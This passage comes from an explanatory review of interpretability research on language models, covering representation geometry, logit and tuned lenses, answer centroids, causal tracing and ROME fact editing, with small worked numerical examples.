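When prompts asked who did something first, a circle fitted calendar dates best in all three main models, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters. When prompts asked about seasons, separate clusters fitted best. Adding noise to the fitted directions impaired the models' reasoning, while equal noise in random directions had little effect. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that models reshape the arrangement to suit the task. However, the competing shapes often had similar stress (fitting error), so the evidence for any particular shape is weaker than the evidence that the states contain the relevant order.

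Clusters are the natural arrangement for categories without an order. If all the categories are equally far apart, three of them form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, both examples of a *simplex*. Tiblias and colleagues cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues in which categories formed the corners of such shapes.

However, unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so they also form a simplex. A simplex may therefore mean only that the model encodes no particular relation between the categories. Distances that differ in line with known relations would be convincing evidence, for example if "dog" were closer to "wolf" than to "trout".

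Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied chemical elements, which have both an order and a repeating pattern. The atomic number rises steadily, while the group (the column in the periodic table) runs from 1 to 18 and starts again. Turning the group into an angle and using the atomic number as height gives a spiral:

(cos θ, sin θ, atomic number), where θ = 360° × group / 18

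They tested the spiral by using it to predict the state of an element they had left out. They fitted a linear map between the other elements' states and their positions on the spiral, then used it to work back from the missing element's position to its state. They inserted this predicted state at layer 20 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, after the words "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element". In over 70% of cases, the model's answer was within 2 of the correct number. A random guess among the first 50 elements would be that close about 10% of the time.

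Lei and Cooper's predictions were poor when they shuffled the atomic numbers or the angles, or used a prompt about plain numbers instead of elements. These baselines show that the method doesn't work with just any set of three coordinates, but not that it needs a spiral. Several other shapes also worked to some extent, and any smooth curve through neighbouring elements might give a nearly correct number.

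Lei and Cooper trained probes to predict an element's group from the model's states on prompts that asked only for the element's atomic number. In the early and middle layers, these probes did as well as probes trained on prompts about the group. In the later layers they did much worse, perhaps because the model keeps less of the information it doesn't need to predict the next token.

### Shapes inherited from word statistics

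Some of the same shapes appear in word embeddings, much simpler models that assign each word one fixed vector based only on which words appear near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, months formed a circle and years formed a rippled curve, and linear probes could recover geographical coordinates.

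Their explanation starts from a score for how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

score(i, j) ≈ ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate this score. For months, the score depends mainly on how far apart the two months are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that it leads to coordinates that follow sine and cosine waves.

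Four seasons are enough to see why. Suppose that the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The following vectors have exactly these dot products:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) |
| Summer | (0, 1) |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) |
| Winter | (0, −1) |

The seasons form a circle although nothing in the calculation refers to time. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary in frequency with the time of year and preserve it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why musical chords form the circle of fifths.

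On this account, a circle of months is poor evidence that a model can calculate with months, which fits the finding that GPT-2 has a clear circle but answers at chance level. If text mentions nearby cities together more often, a model that has absorbed those patterns has still learned something about where cities are. But a high R² for latitude in a large model is less impressive if a table of word vectors achieves a similar one.

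Shuffling the labels can reveal an overly flexible probe, but it doesn't test whether the pattern comes from word statistics, because it destroys the pattern there too. Comparing the model with word embeddings trained on the same names would show how much the model's layers add.

### A curve that the model computes with

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) connects a shape to a mechanism in detail, by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The researchers work at Anthropic, which made the model, so they could examine it even though its weights are not public. To place a line break, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it isn't given the count directly.

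After layer 1, a linear probe could predict the character count with an R² of 0.985. When the team averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. A linear probe can fit such a curve well if the count increases steadily in one direction, even if the curve bends in all the others.

The bends keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without very long vectors for high counts, and they let the model compare counts by rotating them. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the count rose. On a curve, the head can rotate the count so that it matches the width a fixed number of characters before the end of the line.

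In a simplified version with a single circle, each character corresponds to 2°. The line width is 50 characters, or 100°, and the head rotates the count forward by 10 characters, or 20°.

| Characters so far | Product of count and width | Dot product after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.94 |

The dot product peaks 10 characters before the end of the line, and would do so for any other width on the circle. The peak is broad, and one purpose of the extra bends in the real curve is to make nearby counts easier to tell apart.

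Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the directions for character counts to align them with the directions for line widths. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and the matching width had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, the cosine between a count and a slightly larger width was close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the space left than any one of them could.

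Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

The interventions match this account. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long with a limit of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The team also built character sequences that disrupted the counting heads and led the model to misjudge the line.

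This evidence is stronger than a fitted circle because the researchers traced how the model builds the curve, which weights rotate it and how the result affects the output. The model also performs this task well, and the researchers could define the quantity involved exactly, which is harder for most of what a model knows. The curve represents a character count taken from the prompt rather than a remembered fact, and the weights store the procedure for counting.

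## At what depth does the answer to a question appear?

Unlike the character count in the line-breaking study, the answer to "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" doesn't come from the prompt, so it has to reach the prompt's last position somewhere between the input and the output. Researchers have two main ways to find the layer where this happens. They can convert each layer's state into words with the model's own output step, or they can check at which layer the state moves close to the states of other questions with the same answer.

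### The logit lens

The *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output step to a state h from an earlier layer:

token scores = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final state, and the rows of W are the tokens' output vectors. The lens therefore shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these early predictions approached the final one fairly steadily.

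However, the remaining layers do add something, so the lens can give a wrong answer. In the invented example below, the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Argentina" with output vector (1, 0) and "Chile" with output vector (0, 1). The remaining layers add (3, 0) to every state, and the example omits the rescaling.

| Question | State midway | Logit lens | Final state | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
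| First | (1, 2) | Chile | (4, 2) | Argentina |
| Second | (0, 5) | Chile | (3, 5) | Chile |

The midway state already determines both answers, but the lens gets the first one wrong because it ignores the (3, 0).

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found problems with the logit lens in several models. On a sample passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. It also systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4–5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

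### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, which they call the *tuned lens*:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The vector b stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. In the example, b = (3, 0) gives both answers correctly. The matrix A corrects for *representational drift*, which means that the same information can lie along different directions in different layers. Training adjusts A and b to minimise

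Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the model's final probability for each token and q is the probability from the lens. Because the targets are the model's own outputs rather than correct answers, the lens has less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn facts that the model lacks. Its predictions were much closer to the final ones than the logit lens's, and much less biased.

Like other probes, the tuned lens may rely on information that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that mattered most to the lens and erasing them from the model's states. In layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But in Pythia-160M, changing the states had less similar effects on the lens and the output in early layers than in late ones, so the lens's early readings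 are less trustworthy.

Both lenses also predict only the next token. If a model is about to reply "He is a citizen of Argentina", a perfect lens at the end of the prompt would show "He" rather than "Argentina".

### What the lenses find

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied tuned lenses to four models with up to 8 billion parameters in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third for the final output. They conclude that models start with a statistical guess and then refine it.

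But the lens could produce this pattern even if the early layers encoded no guess. If a state contained nothing useful, the lens's best output would be each token's average probability, and its top token would always be a common word like "the". Gupta and colleagues checked for bias by comparing the probability the lens gave common tokens at each layer with their probability at the final layer. The values were similar, but they would also be similar for a lens that only output averages. In a better check, they trained the lens on the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. Even so, the top token in an early layer may show only that the context has not yet had much effect.

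The results for facts are more relevant to Ponce. When the model answered correctly, single-token answers first reached the top rank at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers. The first token of longer answers took until about layer 25, but later tokens needed fewer layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token appeared at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12.

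Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is harder because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Another reason could be that the answer is less familiar, since tokenizers usually split uncommon names into several tokens. Later tokens need less depth because after "New York" a model can often predict "City" without recalling the fact.

In an experiment that didn't rely on the lens, they copied a state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When they did this in early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above other tokens. This suggests that the model determines which kind of answer to give before it selects one of the options.

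### Answer centroids

In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Rana tests whether questions with the same answer end up in the same part of the state space, without using the output vocabulary. This requires many different questions per answer. The 2,256 facts come from the public database Wikidata and have only 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. "Argentina" may be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Each fact also appears in up to two other wordings.

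For each answer a and each layer, the *answer centroid* is the average state at the last position of the prompt:

c_a = (1/n) Σ h

The sum covers the n training questions to which the model gave that answer, whether or not it was correct. If a model answers that Ponce was Chilean, the question about him counts towards the centroid for Chile. Rana used half of the people, towns and other subjects to calculate the centroids and the other half to test them.

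*Readability* is the share of test questions whose state is closest to the centroid of the answer the model gave:

closest answer = the a that minimises |W h − W c_a|

For a country question, the candidates are the countries. W is a *whitening*, which keeps the 128 directions with the most variation and rescales them to equal variance. Suppose the first entry of each state has nothing to do with the answer but varies a hundred times as much as the second, so it dominates the distances. A question has the state (50, 1), and the centroids are (0, 1.2) for Argentina and (45, −1) for Chile. The distance is 5.4 to Chile and 50 to Argentina. After we divide the first entry by 100, the distance is 2.0 to Chile and 0.5 to Argentina, so Argentina is closer.

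*Tightness* measures how closely questions gather around their centroids, without whitening:

tightness = (average squared distance from the centroids to their common centre) / (average squared distance from the questions to their own centroid)

If the average squared distance is 4 from the centroids to their centre and 16 from the questions to their centroids, tightness is 4/16 = 0.25. If the questions then move closer to their centroids, so that the second average falls to 2, tightness rises to 4/2 = 2.

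### A jump within one layer

Readability stayed low in the early layers, then jumped from one layer to the next and remained high. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 32% at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. Rana calls the layer of the jump the *onset* and defines it as the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. Rana located the onset using only training questions, to avoid choosing a layer that suited the test questions.

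| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset layer | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Onset depth | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the onset | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

Readability can jump even when the states change gradually. Suppose each state moves steadily along a line from the wrong centroid, at 0, to the right one, at 10. The closest centroid changes from the wrong one to the right one between 4.9 and 5.1. If most questions pass the midpoint at about the same layer, readability jumps there.

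Tightness, which has no such threshold, rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. The two steps into and out of the onset layer accounted for 16%–32% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5%–13% if every layer had contributed equally. So the states change unusually fast at the onset, but most of the tightening happens in other layers, and it continues for about ten layers after the onset.

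The jump was also much smaller for sports (7–19 percentage points) than for countries, cities and languages (41–52). Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but they also have the fewest candidates and come from a single type of question, so the reason is unclear.

The onset in Llama-3.1-8B is about five layers earlier than where the tuned lens found single-token answers in Llama-3-8B. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models, questions and methods differ. A lens has to rank the answer above every other token in the vocabulary, while Rana's method only has to choose among 10 to 24 candidates. The depth at which an answer "appears" therefore depends partly on how many alternatives the method has to rule out.

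### What do the centroids represent?

Questions with the same answer have other things in common, such as the type of fact or the word the model is about to output. Rana changed how the centroids were calculated, or what the states contained, to test whether these similarities explained the result. All values are readability at 90% of the model's depth.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
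|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard centroids | 94% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Centroids from other types of question | 91% | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| Centroids from other wordings | 94% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Answer words removed | 94% | 90% | 91% | 85% |

In the second row, for example, a centroid for Argentina calculated only from questions about people is used to identify Argentina in questions about towns and films. This works almost as well as the standard method in the three larger models. The table understates the loss in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, because the second row leaves out sports. Standard readability for the remaining kinds of answer was at least 89% in every model, so the loss in Llama-3.2-1B is at least 13 points. Centroids in that model seem to depend partly on the type of question.

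For the last row, Rana removed the output vectors of all tokens in the 62 answers from every state, then recalculated the centroids. Readability hardly changed, so a centroid is more than the direction that makes the model output a word. It could still represent a plan to output that word, since a plan in the middle of the network does not have to lie along the output vectors.

A model's state also tended to be closer to the centroid of the answer it gave than to that of the correct answer. When two models gave different answers, each model's state at the onset was closer to its own answer's centroid in 66%–88% of cases. For some wrong answers, though, the correct answer's centroid was already among the closest at the onset, especially when the model could pick the correct answer from a list.

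These tests cover only short questions with a fixed set of answers, and models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most facts don't share their answer with dozens of others. Ponce's date of birth, for example, has no obvious centroid, although it might have a position on a line or curve of dates.

### Moving a state to another answer

Rana tested whether the models use the centroids by shifting the model's state at one of seven depths, for 121–233 wrong answers per model. Each shift added the difference between the centroid of the right answer and that of the answer the model gave. Shifts at 90% of depth corrected 83%–97% of the answers. Random shifts of equal length corrected 2%–4%, and shifts before the onset corrected 0%–1%. Late shifts towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82%–95% of cases, so the method doesn't depend on the target being true.

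The centroids are further apart in later layers, so moves there are also much larger. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size before and after the onset, and tried larger moves in the early layers of the smallest model.

| Models | Where the move was made | Size relative to the state's length | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | last tested depth before the onset | 5%–8% | 0%–1% |
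| All four | first tested depth from the onset on, half of the usual move | 6%–8% | 4%–16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | before the onset | 17% | at most 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | before the onset | 44% | at most 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | at the onset | 17% | 36% |
| All four | 90% of depth | 42%–49% | 83%–97% |

The size of the moves therefore doesn't explain why early ones fail. The large early moves in Llama-3.2-1B changed up to 28% of replies, but hardly ever to the right answer.

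The late moves have the highest success rate but are weaker evidence that the model uses the centroids. Near the end of the network, a large move may directly change the output to the answer. In the two-token example, suppose the late centroids are (6, 2) for Argentina and (2, 6) for Chile. Moving a state of (3, 5) from Chile to Argentina adds (4, −4) and gives (7, 1). The output step then returns "Argentina" even if no later layer responds to the change. Rana could have tested this by removing the answer words' output vectors from the moves, but did so only for readability.

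At the depth where moves begin to work, many layers still have to process the changed state, and the moves are smaller, so direct writing is a less likely explanation. This depth is also roughly where the answer becomes readable, as we would expect if later layers read the centroids. But the experiments cover only seven depths, so they can't show that the two changes happen at exactly the same layer.

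### How the answer reaches the last position

Rana's suggestion that the answer arrives at the onset and overwrites anything added earlier is untested, but it fits what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they blocked attention to the words other than the subject's name, the probability of the answer fell by 35%–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the name, so the last position seems to receive the relation, such as citizenship, before it receives information about the person.

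Geva and colleagues measured what builds up at the end of the name in the meantime. They projected the states there onto the output vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50%. For Joe Montana, the tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward sublayers in the early layers of GPT-2 lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

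They then read what each attention part adds to the last position. In 68.2% of questions, the model's eventual answer was the top token in this output in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward parts. In the state at the name, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention doesn't just copy the most prominent attribute. On this account, "Argentina" would be one of many attributes present at "Ponce" well before the onset.

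The method has weaknesses. The logit lens is only approximate in early layers, and information can pass between positions before the blocked layers. The experiments also included only questions that the two models answered correctly. Choe and colleagues found differences in Qwen-based models, so the account may fit Qwen2.5-7B less well than it fits Rana's other models.

Some independent evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) replaced the state at one token with an uninformative average state and measured the effect on the answer. In an arithmetic prompt, replacing the state at a token of the problem affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect afterwards. The result was less clear for a question that combined two facts. Rana also found the onset in the middle of this model,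 as one would expect if the last position has received the necessary information by then. A direct test would be to block attention to the name in Rana's questions and check whether the jump disappears.

### Sudden and gradual separation

Rana contrasts the onset with Hangfeng He and Weijie Su's finding that, in networks trained as classifiers, classes separate by a roughly constant factor per layer. At a constant rate, a 20-fold rise in tightness over 32 layers would mean about 10% per layer, or a factor of 1.2 over two layers. If the two steps around the onset account for 16%–32% of the rise, the factor over those steps is 1.6 to 2.6. This difference may arise because the last position of a prompt starts with no information about the subject, so the classes can't separate much until attention brings that information there.

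Classifiers trained for long enough can also show *neural collapse*, which has four parts:

- All states of a class shrink to their average.
- The class averages are equally long and equally far apart, so they form a simplex.
- The classifier's weight vectors line up with the averages.
- The classifier makes the same choice as a rule that picks the nearest average.

The last of these is the same kind of rule that Rana uses for readability. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on simple children's stories. They then looked for the four properties in each model's top layer, treating each possible next token as a class.

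Language models can't meet the conditions for full collapse. A simplex with one corner for each of the stories' 29,233 different tokens needs at least 29,232 dimensions, but the states had at most 1,024. The same text can also have several continuations. Over half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma. The state after "time" is the same in all of them, so it belongs to several classes and can't converge to the average of each.

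Wu and Papyan found a partial collapse. In larger and longer-trained models, states gathered more closely around their class averages, the averages spread out more evenly, and the nearest-average rule agreed with the model's predictions more often. But the averages didn't line up with the output vectors. In 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement with the nearest-average rule accounted for 49% of the variation in prediction error, so model size alone doesn't explain the link between the two.

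Rana's 62 answers avoid some of these obstacles, since they are few enough to form a simplex easily in any of the four models. Grouping questions by the answer the model gives also removes the problem of ambiguous continuations. But it makes clusters in the last layers less surprising, because states that lead to the same output must have something in common there. The clusters in the middle layers are more informative, and Wu and Papyan left the layers below the top for later work.

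### What the remaining layers do

If the answer appears around the middle of the network, the later layers must do something else. Csordás and colleagues studied what layers do at different depths, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B and with ten mathematics problems for most measurements. In much of the first half, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the existing state, which partly erases it. In the second half, layers mostly strengthened the existing state, and their additions were smaller relative to it. Erasure in the first half would fit Rana's suggestion that early changes don't survive, though the models and prompts differ.

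They also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but had little effect on what later layers added or on later tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token. Consistent with this, the logit lens predictions started to approach the final ones around the middle. That alone could just mean that the states start taking on the output format there, but this explanation doesn't apply to the skipping experiments.

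*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, similarly underuse their depth. The pattern isn't limited to models as small as Rana's, but this doesn't show where the onset would be in a larger model. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the states of a small and a large Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best. But Rana's onset came at 47% of depth in one Llama model and 62% in another, so relative depth alone doesn't predict where the onset occurs.

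Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder questions. They compared questions that combined different numbers of facts, and mathematics problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. They measured how strongly each layer influenced later tokens, which may miss computation that affects only the current token. Poulis and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this finding, because their truth probes succeeded on counting and arithmetic only in much later layers than on single facts. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use later layers for later steps, so the transformer design allows this. Rana tested only questions about single facts, so those results can't show whether a second step would make the answer appear in a later layer.

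## Where is a fact stored, and can either method show it?

When a model answers "Argentina" to the question about Aníbal Ponce, the states that lead to the answer exist only during that run, but a stored fact has to be in the weights. Probes and geometric measures examine only the states. Even if we knew the exact onset layer, where the answer reaches the last position, we wouldn't know which weights the answer came from.

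When neither the prompt nor the spelling reveals the answer, a probe that works on new subjects suggests that the fact comes from the weights, but it doesn't show which ones. The fact could be stored in the token vectors, or in the attention or feed-forward weights of any layer up to the probed one. To narrow this down, researchers have to change weights or switch components off, then check that the model loses this fact however the question is worded but keeps other facts. They also have to repeat the test elsewhere in the network, because a change that works in one layer may work just as well in several others.

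There are two main accounts of what such experiments should find. In the lookup account, feed-forward layers recognise a subject and retrieve facts about it. In the geometric account, the subject's vector already contains the facts, and the layers above it only select the one needed to answer the question.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a transformer's layer weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each one as a large set of memories. Each memory has a key k, which is compared with the incoming state x, and a value v, which is added to the output if the two match:

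output = Σ max(0, x·k) v

For example, suppose the state is (2, −1) and three memories have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The dot products are 2, −1 and 1. The second is negative, so that memory adds nothing to the output. If the first and third memories have the values (3, 0) and (1, 1), the output is 2 × (3, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (7, 1).

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 training passages that best matched each key. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In layers 1–9 most patterns were superficial, such as passages that end in "substitutes". In layers 10–16 more patterns concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. However, the students had no random directions for comparison. Similar texts have similar states, so the passages that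 best match a random direction might share patterns too.

To interpret the values, the researchers compared them with the output vectors of all tokens, as the logit lens does with states. They then checked whether each value's top token was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1–10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but over 96% of the memories still did not pair a passage with its next word in this simple way.

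A typical passage also activated 10%–50% of the memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every memory in it. So if a layer stores "Ponce, citizen of, Argentina", the fact is probably spread over many memories. But the study examined patterns in text, and most of them, such as ending with the word "substitutes", aren't facts about the world.

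### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model retrieves a particular fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
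3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put one clean state back, at one position and layer, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Suppose the probability is 0.92 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring a state raises it to 0.5, the effect of that state is 0.499.

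The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

A restored state can bring back the answer without containing it, because later layers can look up the city from a state that only identifies the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues addressed this by restoring a state while holding the later feed-forward parts at that token to their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. The feed-forward parts in between therefore seem to add something the answer depends on.

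From this they proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Geva's 2023 study of GPT-2 and GPT-J later supported a similar sequence. But tracing changes the model's internal states, so they needed another experiment to test whether the weights of those layers store the facts.

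### Rewriting one fact

That experiment was *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which changes one matrix in one feed-forward part. Meng and colleagues use the word "key" differently from the 2020 paper. For them, the key k is the whole list of match strengths that a subject produces in the layer, and the matrix W turns it into the output v = Wk. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has three steps:

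1. Find the subject's key k\* by running the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the match strengths at its last token.
2. Find a new output v\* that makes the complete model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other outputs as little as possible:

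new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. In an invented example with two-entry keys, let C and W both be the identity matrix, so every output initially equals its key. The edit sets the Space Needle's output to (0, 1), which represents Paris.

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
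| Louvre | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The Louvre keeps its output because its key is perpendicular to the Space Needle's. The other landmark has a similar key and moves to Paris as well. A good edit must avoid this, so Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, that includes rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

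| | New answer wins on the edited prompt | New answer wins on paraphrases | Old answer wins for neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Judged by whether the model gave the old or the new answer a higher probability, ROME changed the fact across different wordings and left most neighbouring facts unchanged. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which matched the traces.

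An edit works in only one direction, however. Changing both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and a sentence that gives Seattle first and the landmark second requires two edits. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers doesn't show that the fact was stored there before.

### The traced layer is a poor guide for editing

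Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. Many traces peaked outside layers 4–9, where editing methods usually intervene, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

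score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If tracing finds the place where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a stronger trace. At layer 6, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%.

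These percentages overstate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect failure at the last layer alone. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. Trace strength did predict success on that task, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

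An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the original fact. Suppose the weights in layer 18 add 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 that adds 5 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, although the weights in layer 18 still retrieve Seattle. ROME's second step can find such an override because it adjusts v\* until the complete model gives the new answer. The edit then shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it stores the original fact.

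Later work found that the result of tracing depends on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three prompts was used. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a small rephrasing changed the result from layer 18 to 14. Training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose where to edit, reports a shift from layer 8 to 14 when a Qwen3 model was tuned to follow instructions.

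Other results are more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, trace strength correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other ways of locating facts closely matched tracing in both models, so the weak correlation in Dream doesn't seem to come from a faulty trace.

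In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of a Gemma 3 model worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, but three of those four gains were below half a percentage point. The last layers are also a weak baseline, since ROME did badly at GPT-J's last layer too. A fixed choice of early-to-middle layers, which Hase and colleagues recommend, would have been a stronger one.

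### Relations as linear maps

The geometric account starts from a regularity in the states. Hernandez and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), approximated the step from a subject to an attribute by one linear map per relation:

final state ≈ W s + b

Here s is the state at the subject, and W and b are the same for every subject. For the relation "capital of", the same W and b should turn the state for France into one that leads to "Paris", and the state for Japan into one that leads to "Tokyo". W was estimated from a few examples by measuring how the final state responds to small changes in s.

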